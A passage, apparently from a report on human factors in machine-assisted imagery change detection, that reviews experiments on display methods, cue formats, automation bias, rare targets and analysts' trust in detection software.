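Retraining is the usual response to drift, and the new labels that are easiest to get come from cues that analysts have already confirmed or rejected. These labels leave out the changes that the model missed, so training on them can make it miss more changes of the same kind.

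Suppose 20 of the agency's 100 daily changes involve vehicles under a new kind of netting. The system flags 10 of them and all 80 of the others. Netted vehicles are 20 percent of the real changes but only 11 percent of the confirmed examples. If the developers also treat every image pair without a cue as unchanged, the training data will contain 10 netted vehicles labelled as changes and 10 labelled as unchanged. The next version may give such vehicles lower scores and flag fewer of them, leaving fewer confirmed examples to train the version after that.

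A test set made from reviewed cues leaves out the changes the old model missed. Every real change in the set is one that the old model flagged, so its hit rate is 100 percent. A better model that also found the other ten netted vehicles would score no higher for finding them. If the test treated image pairs without cues as unchanged, it would count those ten detections as false alarms.

A collection built from cues fails Olofsson's condition for a valid sample, which requires every unit to have a known chance of selection greater than zero. Pairs with low scores have no chance of entering the collection. Adding the 300 random checks fixes this, provided the training and testing programs weight each checked pair to count for the 63 pairs it represents. The checks would find only about one miss every six days, so developers would also need planted cases and changes reported by other sources.

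The analysts' decisions aren't perfect labels either. *When Does Seeing Become Believing* (Matzen, 2022) showed in experiments that people notice fewer of a model's errors as it becomes more accurate, so analysts will approve some errors, which then enter the training data. Checkers should therefore judge the random pairs without seeing the score.

Pierson writes that classification rules routinely keep developers from the images they need to retrain models as adversaries adapt, and that approval procedures often prevent changes to a model once it is approved. An agency can still keep records that will be useful later. Its database needs separate entries for "an analyst looked and found no change" and "nobody looked", because a developer who sees a blank field for both will probably read both as "unchanged".

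## Showing the cue to the analyst

An analyst can receive a correct cue and still overlook the change, or see it and dismiss it as a shadow. How often this happens depends partly on what the screen shows her. In the airfield example, the software has flagged a 300-metre strip of bare soil. It can display the old and new images side by side, or alternate them in the same place, which people call flicker. It can show its score or hide it, and it can show the cue as soon as she opens the image or only after she has searched it herself. It also has to mark the strip in some way, and each way has a drawback:

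| Form of cue | What the analyst sees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hard box | A border around the place | Looks the same whether the score is just above the threshold or far above it |
| Change mask | Colour over the changed pixels | Can cover the object she needs to identify |
| Graded highlighting | Colour that deepens as the score rises | Faint marks are easy to overlook, and many of them clutter the image |
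| Ranked list | Small pictures of candidates, highest score first | Leaves out everything below the cut-off |

### Why people miss changes in plain view

Change blindness is the failure to notice a change that is fully visible. Side-by-side images make it more likely because the analyst has to remember a spot in the left image while she looks at the same spot in the right one. She can remember only a few details at a time, so checking a whole airfield takes hundreds of these comparisons, and she will probably skip places where she expects no change.

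With flicker, the analyst doesn't have to remember one image while looking at the other. Unchanged objects stay still, while a newly parked truck blinks on and off. Klingberg and colleagues, who called the method apparent motion, wrote that a tank that has driven forward seems to jump back and forth, and a building with a new extension seems to grow and shrink. People notice movement easily, so these changes attract their attention.

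The method needs well-aligned images, since the edges of an unchanged building also jump when the images are misaligned. The software should also load both images before it starts switching between them, because even a brief blank screen makes the whole picture seem to change and hides the real change.

### The Boeing experiments with flicker

For their 1963 study, Klingberg and colleagues built a viewer that could show two photographs side by side or alternate them, showing each for a third of a second at a time. In an earlier trial with this equipment, nine US Army photointerpreters and nine untrained Boeing employees looked for changes that an artist had added to aerial photographs. With the photographs side by side, the Army interpreters missed 76 percent of the changes and the untrained people 78 percent. When the viewer flickered between them, the Army interpreters missed 34 percent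 and the untrained people 41 percent.

In the three larger experiments that followed, the "trained" participants were Boeing employees who had once studied or practised photointerpretation but no longer did it for a living, so the results may not apply to working analysts.

| Experiment | Display | Changes found (%) | Seconds per pair | False reports per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: both groups | Flicker | 39 | 160 | 0.87 |
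| | Side by side | 17 | 205 | 0.36 |
| 2: untrained | Flicker | 53 | 143 | 1.68 |
| | Side by side | 48 | 167 | 1.51 |
| 2: trained | Flicker | 50 | 128 | 0.93 |
| | Side by side | 42 | 160 | 1.18 |
| 3: both groups | Flicker | 35 | 93 | 0.27 |
| | Side by side | 37 | 101 | 0.33 |

The first experiment tested 12 trained and 12 untrained people. An aircraft had taken both photographs in each pair moments apart on the same pass, so the light and season matched. The camera angle differed by 58 degrees, but this made all unchanged objects appear to move in roughly the same direction, so a real change stood out. Flicker more than doubled the share of changes found and saved 45 seconds per pair.

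Flicker also more than doubled the number of false reports. The pairs contained 1.5 changes on average, so about 40 percent of reports were correct with either display. Flicker therefore led people to report more changes without making each report less reliable, which is worthwhile if someone checks the reports afterwards.

Flicker helped less with low-contrast photographs, because objects that barely stand out from their background seem to move very little when the images alternate. In the photographs with the most contrast, people found 58 percent of the changes with flicker and 22 percent with the images side by side. In those with the least, they found 18 percent with flicker and 9 percent side by side.

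In the second experiment, 18 untrained and eight trained people compared photographs from separate flights over the United States, most of them years apart. They looked for changes to one class of object, such as roads or non-residential buildings. Flicker still saved 25 to 30 seconds per pair, but the improvement in the share of changes found was small enough to be due to chance. In a second analysis, which combined the terrain types, the untrained group's share rose significantly, from 45 to 52 percent. Klingberg and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the planned one.

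Nobody knew how many real changes these photographs contained. The researchers counted only changes that at least one person had found and that they could confirm on enlargements, so the true hit rates were probably lower than the reported ones. Blur clearly made changes harder to find. Trained people found 59 percent of the counted changes in the sharpest images but only 34 percent in the most blurred.

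The most likely reason flicker helped less here is that the images also contained irrelevant changes. When a new hangar is the only difference between two images, only the hangar blinks. But if 200 shadows, trees and cars blink too, the analyst has to examine them one at a time, much as she would with the images side by side.

The third experiment was meant to test this explanation with photographs of a Seattle suburb taken five, ten and 15 months apart. An artist added anti-aircraft batteries, and 12 trained and 12 untrained people looked for them. Neither the display nor the time between photographs made a significant difference. But people could recognise a battery's distinctive layout in one photograph without comparing the two, so this is poor evidence about how well flicker reveals change. The batteries were also small and faint.

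Klingberg and colleagues recommended repeating flights along the same path, at the same height and time of day, to make flicker more useful. An agency that uses satellites can get some of the same benefit by choosing a baseline image taken from a similar angle and at a similar time of year. It should also let the analyst switch to side-by-side images when too much of the picture is blinking.

Training made little difference to how many changes people found in any of the experiments. In the first experiment, however, the trained group correctly identified 86 percent of the changes they found, compared with 70 percent for the untrained group. These results give some support to having briefly trained people find changes and experienced analysts interpret them.

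### Adding a change mask

In *Evaluating user interfaces supporting change detection in aerial images*, Hild, Saur and colleagues (2018) tested flicker again, along with change masks made with Saur and Krüger's algorithm. Twelve people, none of them expert analysts, did 68 tasks, 58 with pairs of still images and 10 with pairs of drone videos. They were told what kind of change to look for, such as parked cars or people, and marked each change they saw.

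The videos lasted about four seconds, and the two in each pair were filmed hours apart. The mask raised both hit rate and precision:

| Display of drone videos | Hit rate without mask (%) | Hit rate with mask (%) | Precision without mask (%) | Precision with mask (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 51 | 76 | 67 | 80 |
| Flicker | 56 | 84 | 78 | 90 |

But participants always watched each pair of videos without the mask first, then immediately again with it. The second result therefore includes the benefit of a second look. If people remembered every change they had found and again had a 56 percent chance of finding each remaining one, they would reach 81 percent without the mask. In practice people tend to miss the same things twice, so the mask probably did help. To find out how much, the researchers would have had to show some pairs twice without it.

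With still images, too, participants finished their own search before pressing a key to show the mask. The study therefore tests the mask as a way for people to check their own work. It doesn't show what would happen if analysts saw the mask first and searched only the areas it marked, which is how an agency would save time.

The choice of display could matter more than the mask. In one set of aerial photographs, which the researchers had edited to add or remove objects with little other change, people did better with flicker and no mask than with side-by-side images and a mask. With both flicker and a mask, the hit rate on still images reached 95 percent.

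Flicker again lost its advantage when there was a lot of irrelevant change. On aerial photographs taken several years apart, without masks, the hit rate was 85 percent with flicker and 80 percent side by side, while precision was 83 percent with flicker and 87 percent side by side. Neither difference was statistically significant. Yet all 12 participants preferred flicker for every set of images, including this one, so an agency shouldn't choose a display only by asking analysts which they like.

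### Boxes, graded highlighting and confidence

A box shows the analyst that a score has crossed the threshold, but not by how much. Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, tested whether people search better when they can see how confident the software is. They recruited members of the public online to look for McDonald's restaurants in black-and-white satellite images that a neural network had already searched. Some images had red boxes wherever the network's confidence exceeded 0.5, some had a red tint that grew stronger as its confidence rose, and the rest had no marks.

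In the first test, every image contained one restaurant. People who tried both graded highlighting and plain images typically took 5.4 seconds to find it with highlighting and 9.7 seconds without. A separate group took 5.2 seconds with graded highlighting and 7.4 seconds with boxes.

The next two tests each had 90 people, who saw all three kinds of image. A third of the images contained no restaurant. In one test, a buzzer sounded after a wrong click and people could try again. In the other, they could give only one answer, which was much harder.

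| Test | No highlighting | Boxes | Graded highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants found when people could try again (%) | 44 | 63 | 71 |
| Restaurants found with one answer (%) | 18 | 29 | 34 |

Both kinds of highlighting also led people to mark more restaurants that weren't there. To account for this, Kneusel and Mozer calculated d′, a measure of how well someone separates targets from everything else, where zero means guessing. It was 1.90 with no highlighting, 2.49 with boxes and 2.70 with graded highlighting. The network alone scored between 1.97 and 2.19, so people using its output did better than people alone or the network alone. The advantage of graded highlighting over boxes was only borderline when they calculated d′ for each person separately.

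Graded highlighting slows people down when there is nothing to find. People took 11.3 seconds with graded highlighting to decide that an image contained no restaurant, compared with 9.6 seconds with boxes and 9.4 with no highlighting. An agency would notice this delay more than the participants did, because most of its images contain no relevant change.

The comparison also put boxes at a disadvantage. Each image had between two and 15 of them, typically six, but at most one restaurant. With graded highlighting, people could start with the strongest red. They might have done equally well with boxes numbered in order of confidence, which Kneusel and Mozer did not test. The participants were beginners looking for objects in single images, so the results are only indirect evidence about analysts comparing images from two dates.

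If an agency shows confidence, it should not print the network's raw score as a percentage. In the earlier example, an image pair that scored 0.9 had only a 4 percent chance of containing a real change. A statement such as "About 1 in 25 cues like this have been real" is more useful, provided someone has recorded how past cues turned out. The agency can also hide the score until the analyst asks for it. Kneusel and Mozer cite radiology studies in which doctors could query a suspicious spot for its score, and they judged such spots better than doctors who had only the usual marks.

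### Ranked lists and the search for missile sites

When the area is large, analysts save the most time by not having to look at most of it. Marcum and colleagues measured the time saved in 2017 by searching for surface-to-air missile sites in about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. Three students with some experience of satellite images took between 42 and 77 hours to search the area by eye, or 60 on average.

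Their software reduced the same area to a ranked list of about 2,100 candidates. A reviewer saw each candidate close up and in its surroundings, and pressed a key to accept or reject it. Four beginners took 42 minutes on average to go through the list. Both groups had an F1 score of about 90 percent. Two more experienced reviewers took 43 minutes and scored 97 percent.

After adjusting for a small difference in area, Marcum and colleagues calculated that the beginners were 81 times faster. This excludes the time the computers needed to process the images, about 13 hours. Different people did the two searches, and there were only 16 sites to find, so the equal accuracy may be partly luck. One beginner found only 11 of the sites, while the others found 14 or 15.

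At most 15 of the 2,100 candidates were real, a precision of less than 1 percent. The list was still useful because a reviewer could reject a candidate in little more than a second. A missile site has launch pads arranged in a ring or semicircle, which people can recognise at a glance. Agencies can therefore set a low alert threshold for targets like this. Reviewing 2,100 cues like the strip of soil at the airfield would take days, because the analyst has to compare each one with older images and reports.

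All six reviewers missed one site because it was not on the list. The network had detected it with almost complete confidence, but a clean-up rule deleted any detection with no others beside it. All three students who searched by eye found the site.

The same research group later worked on better ways to rank the candidates. In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) used networks to detect the component objects of a site and combined the detections by location. Showing those components with each candidate on the list would also give the reviewer a reason for it.

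### Whether the machine or the analyst searches first

When the machine searches first, the analyst can't confirm a change she is never shown, as with the deleted missile site. If the machine flags 90 percent of real changes and the analyst confirms 90 percent of those, together they find 81 percent of real changes (0.9 × 0.9).

If the analyst and the machine search independently instead, a change is lost only when both miss it. If the machine finds 90 percent of changes and the analyst finds 80 percent, both miss 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 percent, and together they find 98 percent. However, the analyst has to search every pair of images. For the agency that compares 20,000 pairs a day, this takes 667 hours at two minutes a pair, while reviewing the machine's 1,085 cues takes 36 hours.

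The figure of 98 percent is also too high, because the analyst still has to confirm the machine's finds. Of 100 changes, she finds 80 herself, and the machine flags 18 of the other 20. If she confirms 90 percent of those 18, the total is about 96.

The total is lower still if the analyst and the machine tend to miss the same changes. The calculation assumes that she finds 80 percent of the changes the machine misses, the same rate as for all the others. But a vehicle under trees or in deep shadow is hard for both of them to detect. If she misses 60 percent of the changes the machine misses, then both miss 6 percent of all changes, and together they find 94 percent. After she has reviewed the cues, the total is about 93 percent. In the worst case, she misses everything the machine misses, and her long search finds nothing that the machine could not have shown her.

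| Workflow | Real changes found, out of 100 | Analyst hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst searches alone | 80 | 667 |
| Machine searches, analyst reviews its cues | 81 | 36 |
| Both search, analyst then reviews the cues, no shared blind spots | 96 | 703 |
| Both search, analyst then reviews the cues, some shared blind spots | 93 | 703 |

An analyst who lets the machine search first finds as many changes as one working alone, in about a twentieth of the time. Adding the manual search takes 44 hours for each extra change found, or nearly 60 if the analyst and the machine tend to miss the same changes.

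An agency can measure how often analysts miss the same changes as the machine by showing them, without cues, a mix of ordinary image pairs and pairs in which the machine is known to have missed a change. People and machines sometimes have different strengths. Kneusel and Mozer suggest that their network was better at recognising fine details of roofs and parking lots, while people knew that restaurants tend to be on main roads.

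When the cue appears can also affect how well people search. Kneusel and Mozer describe a 2004 study by Zheng and colleagues in which marks on medical images had little effect if radiologists saw them after making a first judgement. When the marks appeared with the image, the radiologists did worse and missed more of the unmarked targets. In Kneusel and Mozer's own experiment, the boxes were visible from the start, but people found about as many of the restaurants that the network had scored below 0.5 as they did with no highlighting. The evidence is mixed, and other researchers have studied the question by giving people deliberately wrong cues.

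An agency can let the machine search first over wide areas that nobody would otherwise examine. At the few sites where a miss would be most serious, the analyst can search first and then reveal the cues. This takes ten hours for 300 image pairs, plus the time to review the cues. The software should save her answers before showing her any cues, so that the agency can later tell which changes she found herself and which she would have missed.

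## What machine errors do to analysts' judgements

Automation bias includes both accepting a false cue and overlooking a change that the machine did not mark. In the first case, an analyst might report a drainage trench at an airfield as a new taxiway. In the second, an analyst might open an image without marks, assume that nothing has happened and close it, although a new strip of bare soil is in plain view.

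Relying on the machine too little is costly as well. After a week of false cues about shadows, the analyst may reject the cue about the taxiway without opening the images. Or she may check every cue and then search every uncued image too, so that she makes few mistakes but the system saves her no time. An agency needs a different test for each of these failures:

| Failure | How an agency could detect it |
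|---|---|
| Accepting false cues | A second analyst checks a sample of confirmed cues |
| Overlooking uncued changes | Staff plant known changes without cues and count how many the analysts report |
| Ignoring cues | A second analyst checks a sample of rejected cues, starting with the fastest rejections |
| Checking everything | The agency compares the hours spent per image with and without the system |

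### False boxes and missing boxes

Sandia National Laboratories in the United States ran some of the most detailed experiments, using software for nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether countries are diverting nuclear material. *Evaluating The Cognitive Impacts Of Errors From Analytical Tools In The International Nuclear Safeguards Domain* reports that the safeguards department of the International Atomic Energy Agency has said it has zero tolerance for missed targets in some machine-learning tools. No model can meet that standard alone, so it matters whether people find the targets it misses.

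*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with people recruited online. Each image showed ten grey letters on a cloudy background, and participants had to decide whether any of them was a T with a perfectly centred crossbar. Such a T appeared in 60 percent of the images. In four of the experiments, a blue box marked the letter that a machine-learning model had supposedly picked out. The researchers actually placed the boxes themselves, without a model, so that they could control how often the boxes were wrong. They told participants that the model could make mistakes, but never told them whether their own answers were right.

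Without boxes, 37 people judged 80 percent of the images correctly and found about 74 percent of the Ts. Another 208 people then did the task with boxes that were right between 50 and 95 percent of the time. Even the worst boxes helped: overall accuracy was 87 percent with the 50-percent model and 97 percent with the 95-percent one. People also answered faster as the model improved. But they did much worse on the images where it was wrong, especially if it had missed a T:

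| Model accuracy (%) | All images judged correctly (%) | False boxes rejected (%) | Unmarked Ts found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 80 | – | 74 |
| 70 | 91 | 94 | 66 |
| 80 | 93 | 97 | 67 |
| 90 | 96 | 89 | 52 |

When the model missed a T, people were less likely to find it than people who had no model. The table probably understates the harm, because the 208 people with boxes had a qualification for consistently good work on the recruitment platform, which the 37 people without boxes did not need. The 587 people in the next experiment did not need it either. Those whose model's only errors were misses found 48 percent of the unmarked Ts when the model was 70 percent accurate and 37 percent when it was 90 percent accurate. Part of the gap between people with and without boxes may come from the screening. The researchers excluded anyone who judged fewer than 60 percent of the images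 correctly, and a careless person could pass that mark more easily with boxes.

Response times suggest that the two kinds of mistake have different causes. People who accepted a false box answered faster than people who rejected it, so they had probably not looked closely at the letter inside. When the model missed a T, wrong answers took about as long as right ones, which suggests that people had searched for the T and failed to find it. People can reject a false box after looking at one letter, but they may have to look at all ten to find an unmarked T.

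The averages also hide large differences between people. In the groups whose model's only errors were false boxes, most participants rejected nearly all of them. But five of the 30 or so people with the 70-percent model accepted all or almost all of them, as did 11 with the 90-percent model. An agency that looks only at its team's average could easily overlook the few analysts who confirm everything.

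Matzen and colleagues asked the 208 people to estimate how accurate the model had been, but did not measure trust directly. Sixty-eight were right, 98 guessed too low and 42 too high. Among people with the 50-percent model, those who overestimated its accuracy were correct on 67 percent of the images where it was wrong, compared with 85 percent for those who estimated it correctly. These groups were small, and the causation could run either way, since someone who fails to notice a model's errors will also think it more accurate.

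### Why people miss rare changes

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. One cause is that someone who has found nothing in 100 images starts to spend less time on each, and may stop searching an image before reaching the target. Another is that she wants stronger evidence before reporting anything, because nearly every suspicious shape so far has been a shadow.

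The rule for setting an alert threshold can be used to estimate how large the second effect might be. Suppose an analyst's impression of an image works like a score, and that images with a real change score two standard deviations higher on average than those without. If she considers a miss and a false report equally bad, she should report a change only when the likelihood ratio is above (1 − p) / p, where p is the share of images with a change. The results depend heavily on p:

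| Images with a real change | Real changes reported (%) | Unchanged images falsely reported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 84 | 16 |
| 1 in 10 | 46 | 2 |
| 1 in 200 | 5 | 0.01 |

Her eyesight is equally good in all three cases. Real observers probably don't adjust this far, and an analyst shouldn't if she knows that a miss is much worse than a false report. But she can become more reluctant to report without noticing.

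Cueing makes this problem worse for uncued images. At the agency that compares 20,000 pairs a day, one in 12 cued pairs contains a real change, but only one in 1,900 uncued pairs does. The people who check 300 random uncued pairs to measure the system's misses therefore work in nearly the worst conditions for finding any. If they overlook half of the changes the system missed, the agency will overestimate the system's hit rate. Adding a few planted changes to each day's sample gives the checkers something to find and measures how often they miss it.

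The changes in that pile are also likely to be hard to see. In aerial images, people most often miss objects that are small or blurred, or whose colour differs from the example they have in mind. Several of these traits also make objects harder for software to detect.

Matzen and colleagues think that a good model's errors are hard to notice, too, because they are rare. Their experiments varied how rare the errors were, but the target Ts stayed common. An analyst looking for a change that the software missed has to cope with both rare changes and rare errors.

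### Cues that are easy to follow

Some cues make people less careful than other cues do. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, asked 56 psychology students to search a room containing 48 objects made of toy blocks. Each student wore a headset that overlaid graphics on their view. Before every search, the headset showed a picture of the target for five seconds. The student then searched with no help, with an arrow pointing to the target, with a small map marking it, or with its picture still on display.

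Half of the students received cues that were always right, while 17 percent of the cues given to the other half were wrong. When a cue was wrong, the target was not in the room, and the arrow or map indicated a similar object. The correct response was to select a plain blue block that meant "not present". The researchers had warned the second group that they might not be able to rely fully on the cues.

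Students chose correctly 89 percent of the time when the arrow was right and 13 percent when it was wrong. A correct arrow also made them about ten seconds faster than they were without a cue. Results with the map were nearly the same. With the picture, accuracy was 80 percent when the target was in the room and 43 percent when it was not, but searches took about 15 seconds longer than with the arrow.

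This comparison is biased in favour of the picture, because the picture still showed the right object when the arrow pointed to the wrong one. Each student also saw only two wrong cues of each kind, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Some students would probably have chosen the similar object without any cue. But the difference between 89 and 13 percent is far too large for these problems to explain.

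The time needed to overrule a cue helps explain why people followed it. Warden and colleagues use a simple formula for the average time to find one target among similar objects:

search time = a + nT/2

Here n is the number of objects, T is the time needed to inspect one, and a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. The formula divides by two because people find the target, on average, halfway through the search. T is estimated at about 0.4 seconds, so finding a target among 48 objects takes about ten seconds plus a. To establish that the target is absent, a person has to inspect all 48, which takes about 19 seconds plus a. A student with an arrow has to inspect only one object. Students who followed a wrong arrow took 11 seconds on average, while those who overruled it took 41.

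Inspecting 300 places in an image at 0.4 seconds each takes two minutes. An analyst with a long queue of images has a strong reason to accept a plausible cue instead of inspecting every place.

An analyst who checks a change cue should do better than these students' 13 percent, because she can keep both images open and does not have to remember what the site looked like. She would lose some of that advantage if her agency's software showed only the new image with a mark on it.

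### Cues on real radar images

In these experiments, the researchers chose when the boxes and arrows would be wrong. By contrast, *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar*, by See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), reports a study for the US Air Force that used the output of a real detection program on real radar images. Twelve volunteers, none with operational experience of radar, had to find a Scud missile launcher parked near two other military vehicles. They saw 180 images with cues and the same 180 without. Every image contained the launcher, so they only had to locate it.

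In every cued image, boxes marked the four spots that the program scored highest. Average accuracy was 79 percent with or without the boxes, and speed did not change either. But the boxes raised the volunteers' confidence from 4.1 to 4.4 on a six-point scale. The increase was largest among scattered trees, the hardest background, where confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.8 while accuracy went from 63 to 62 percent. An agency that asks its analysts whether cues help could therefore get a misleading answer.

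The unchanged average concealed differences that depended on where the boxes were:

| Boxes | Launcher found on open ground (%) | Beside a line of trees (%) | Among scattered trees (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 95 | 80 | 63 | 79 |
| Four boxes, none on a vehicle | 100 | 61 | 51 | 71 |
| Boxes on the launcher and one other vehicle | 95 | 91 | 53 | 80 |
| Boxes on all three vehicles | 86 | 96 | 82 | 88 |

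See and colleagues conclude that people did worse with four false cue boxes than with none. The false boxes did no harm when the launcher was on open ground, because it was so easy to see. When it was beside the trees, the boxes seem to have drawn people's attention away from it.

Some of the apparent harm from false boxes could come from the images themselves. The program placed the boxes according to what it could detect, so the images in which it missed all three vehicles may have been harder for people as well. The figure of 79 percent without boxes covers all 180 images, not just the 60 in which every box was false. A fairer comparison would use those 60 images with and without boxes. The volunteers saw them both ways, but See and colleagues do not make that comparison in their main analysis.

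### Too many false cues

Too many false cues can also make a cue system useless. See and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment by Jauer and colleagues in which people found 67 percent of targets in radar images without help. They found 93 percent with software that produced no false cues, 90 percent with one false cue per image, and 67 percent with three. In a 1980 experiment by Fulkerson, cues made people faster and more accurate only when each image had a single false cue. Participants disliked having more than four, but also found too few disconcerting.

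See and colleagues conclude from this and other work that cues help most when the software finds at least 70 percent of targets and produces no more than four false cues per image. An agency can't apply the limit on false cues directly to change detection. The images in these experiments generally contained something to find, so three false cues per image meant about three for every real target. The agency with 20,000 pairs a day has about ten false cues for every real change.

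False cues take up time even when people don't believe them. Matzen and colleagues describe an experiment by Dixon and colleagues in which people did a tracking task while using alerts to monitor another system. Frequent false alarms slowed them down, because they had to evaluate every alert, and they made more errors even when the alerts were right. When the alerts missed many faults, people watched the raw data more closely and did better overall. In other experiments, too, false alarms reduced people's willingness to act on alerts more than misses did.

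Whether an agency should worry more about analysts ignoring real cues or accepting false ones therefore depends on its detector's precision, the share of cues that are real. In the Sandia experiment with 208 people, 89 percent of the 90-percent model's boxes were on a real T, so accepting every box was a reasonable shortcut. At the agency, 8 percent of cues are real. An analyst who rejected them all without looking would be right 92 percent of the time but would miss every change the system had found. Analysts are likely to neglect cues in this way during a wide-area search, and more likely to accept them carelessly when using a well-tuned detector at a familiar site.

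### Experts and novices

Nearly all of these participants were students, online workers or volunteers, and the sessions were short. The Sandia group has directly compared experts with non-experts once. In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues asked people to look for the curved cooling towers of power stations in ordinary photographs that also showed smokestacks, windmills and plumes of steam. The participants were a small number of nuclear fuel cycle experts and a group recruited online who presumably knew little about the subject. The simulated model was right 80 percent of the time.

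Correct machine-drawn boxes helped both novices and experts. Wrong or missing boxes made the novices less accurate than they were without machine help. The experts did no worse with wrong output than with none. One likely reason is that an expert can tell at once whether a boxed tower is a cooling tower, while an unsure novice defers to the box.

This is encouraging, but a handful of experts is too few to rule out moderate harm. They also knew the nuclear fuel cycle well and were looking at easily recognisable buildings. Gastelum and colleagues expect safeguards experts to behave more like novices when judging unfamiliar equipment. The same might be true of an imagery analyst who starts covering a new country or using a new type of radar image.

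The type of task matters as well as the person. *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks*, another Sandia paper, found that simulated machine learning help affected people differently in a safeguards task and in a general visual search. Percentages from the letter experiments are therefore poor predictors of how many changes analysts will miss. The direction of the effects is more reliable, since people in the headset, letter and photograph experiments all tended to follow wrong cues or miss unmarked targets.

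Working analysts might do better than the participants because they know their sites, can consult older images and reports, and have colleagues who review their work. But they might also do worse, because targets are rarer in their work and they have to keep searching for months instead of an hour or so. Most of the images in these experiments contained targets, whereas an analyst may see one in every 200 images.

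### How far the comparison with radiology holds

Like imagery analysts, radiologists are highly trained and use software to help them search complicated images for rare targets. Early software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms did not make radiologists more accurate in routine screening, although newer AI systems have performed better in randomised trials. Matzen and colleagues cite several experiments in which accurate marks helped people find cancers, but people were very likely to miss a cancer that the software had not marked. These results resemble those of the letter experiments, which suggests that the problem extends beyond artificial tasks.

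The comparison with radiology is weaker because imagery analysts have more trouble finding out who was right. If a radiologist confirms a suspicious spot, a biopsy can show whether it was cancer, and a cancer she missed will often cause symptoms later. A hospital can therefore count both false alarms and misses, even if it takes years. An imagery agency may never learn what was inside a building, and if an adversary moves a launcher before anyone notices it, nothing later reveals the miss.

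An adversary who learns how an agency's software works can start parking vehicles where the software performs badly. Tumours don't change their appearance to defeat a detector, so a hospital can reasonably expect software tested on last year's patients to work on similar patients this year.

A relevant change in imagery is also less clearly defined than a cancer diagnosis. Pathologists sometimes disagree about a tissue sample, but they share criteria for what counts as cancer. Whether a new fence is a relevant change depends on the analyst's question, and two analysts may reasonably disagree. A successful trial in radiology is therefore good evidence that trained people can work well with imperfect software, but not that a particular agency's analysts do.

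### Which countermeasures have worked

The last two Sandia experiments tested whether different instructions would make people catch more errors. About 100 people received each version. The table averages their results for models that were 70, 80 and 90 percent accurate.

| Instruction | False boxes rejected (%) | Unmarked Ts found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge all images correctly | 43 | 26 |
| Images with a T matter most | 49 | 31 |
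| Images without a T matter most | 57 | 42 |
| Look out for any model errors | 59 | 37 |
| Look out for false boxes | 47 | 29 |
| Look out for missed Ts | 43 | 31 |

A general warning about errors improved both results compared with the plain instruction. A specific warning that the model might miss a T helped little. People found the most unmarked Ts when they were told that images without a T mattered most, probably because they took this to mean they should search every image without a box before declaring it empty. They also spent longer on those images.

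An agency could adapt this by asking analysts to confirm that an uncued image shows no new construction, which is a definite task, instead of reminding them that the software makes mistakes. But even with the best instruction, participants missed 58 percent of the unmarked Ts, and nobody tested whether its effect would last beyond one session.

The mix of errors may also affect how alert people are. Among people with a 90-percent model, those who saw mostly misses rejected 50 percent of the false boxes and found 26 percent of the unmarked Ts. Those who saw mostly false boxes rejected 89 percent and found 44 percent. The difference in finding unmarked Ts could be due to chance, but Matzen and colleagues suggest that easily noticed errors keep people vigilant in general. This fits with Fulkerson's finding that participants felt uneasy when there were too few false cues.

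Gastelum and colleagues recommend a lower alert threshold, because people correct false cues more easily than misses. They expect a senior colleague or a technical specialist to help dismiss the extra false cues. The advice makes sense for cues that an analyst can reject at a glance, such as the candidates in the search for missile sites. It is riskier for changes that take minutes to check. In the letter experiments, a lower threshold would add false boxes to a set of images, most of which contained a target. At the agency, where real changes are rare, it would add hundreds of false cues a day to a queue that analysts already have good reason to ignore.

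## How analysts decide whether to trust a system

An imagery analyst rarely has the figures she would need to judge a change detector. She knows how many of last week's cues were false, because she opened them, but not how many changes the software missed. She may know roughly how it works, who built it and why, and she hears what nearby colleagues think of it. She has to decide how much to trust it based on this information.

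### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on trust between people in *Trust in automation* and asked how much of it applies to machines. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, an analyst's beliefs about a system shape her trust, and her trust shapes her intention to use it. She acts on that intention only if circumstances allow, so she may trust the software but skip its cues because she has no time to open them.

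An analyst's confidence in her own skill also affects how much she trusts a system. Lee and See describe a study in which a navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in an unfamiliar one. Similarly, an analyst who has watched the same airfield for ten years may lose more trust in a system that makes errors there than an analyst new to the site would.

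Lee and See sort the information that supports trust under three headings:

| Basis of trust | What it covers | Example at the airfield |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the system does and how well it has done it | It flagged the last taxiway, but sent five false cues when it snowed |
| Process | How it works, and whether the method suits the situation | It uses a three-week-old baseline, so it may miss slow digging |
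| Purpose | Why somebody built it, and whether she is using it for that | Its developers trained it to find construction, not vehicles |

A new user has no experience of how well a system performs. In one experiment, operators who had read what the automation was for trusted its purpose at first and judged its dependability only later. New users can also draw on what colleagues say, whether or not it is accurate. In another experiment, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this.

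Trust is well calibrated only if it follows differences in performance. Lee and See call this resolution, and it is poor if an analyst trusts an excellent detector only slightly more than a bad one. Trust also needs specificity, meaning that it applies to a particular function or set of conditions. An analyst might trust the software to find vehicles but not to identify them, and to find them in July but not in snow. In a more recent review, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) also conclude that trust in AI varies with the system, the person and the context. An agency would therefore learn very little from a survey question about whether analysts "trust AI".

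### Thirty incidents from intelligence work

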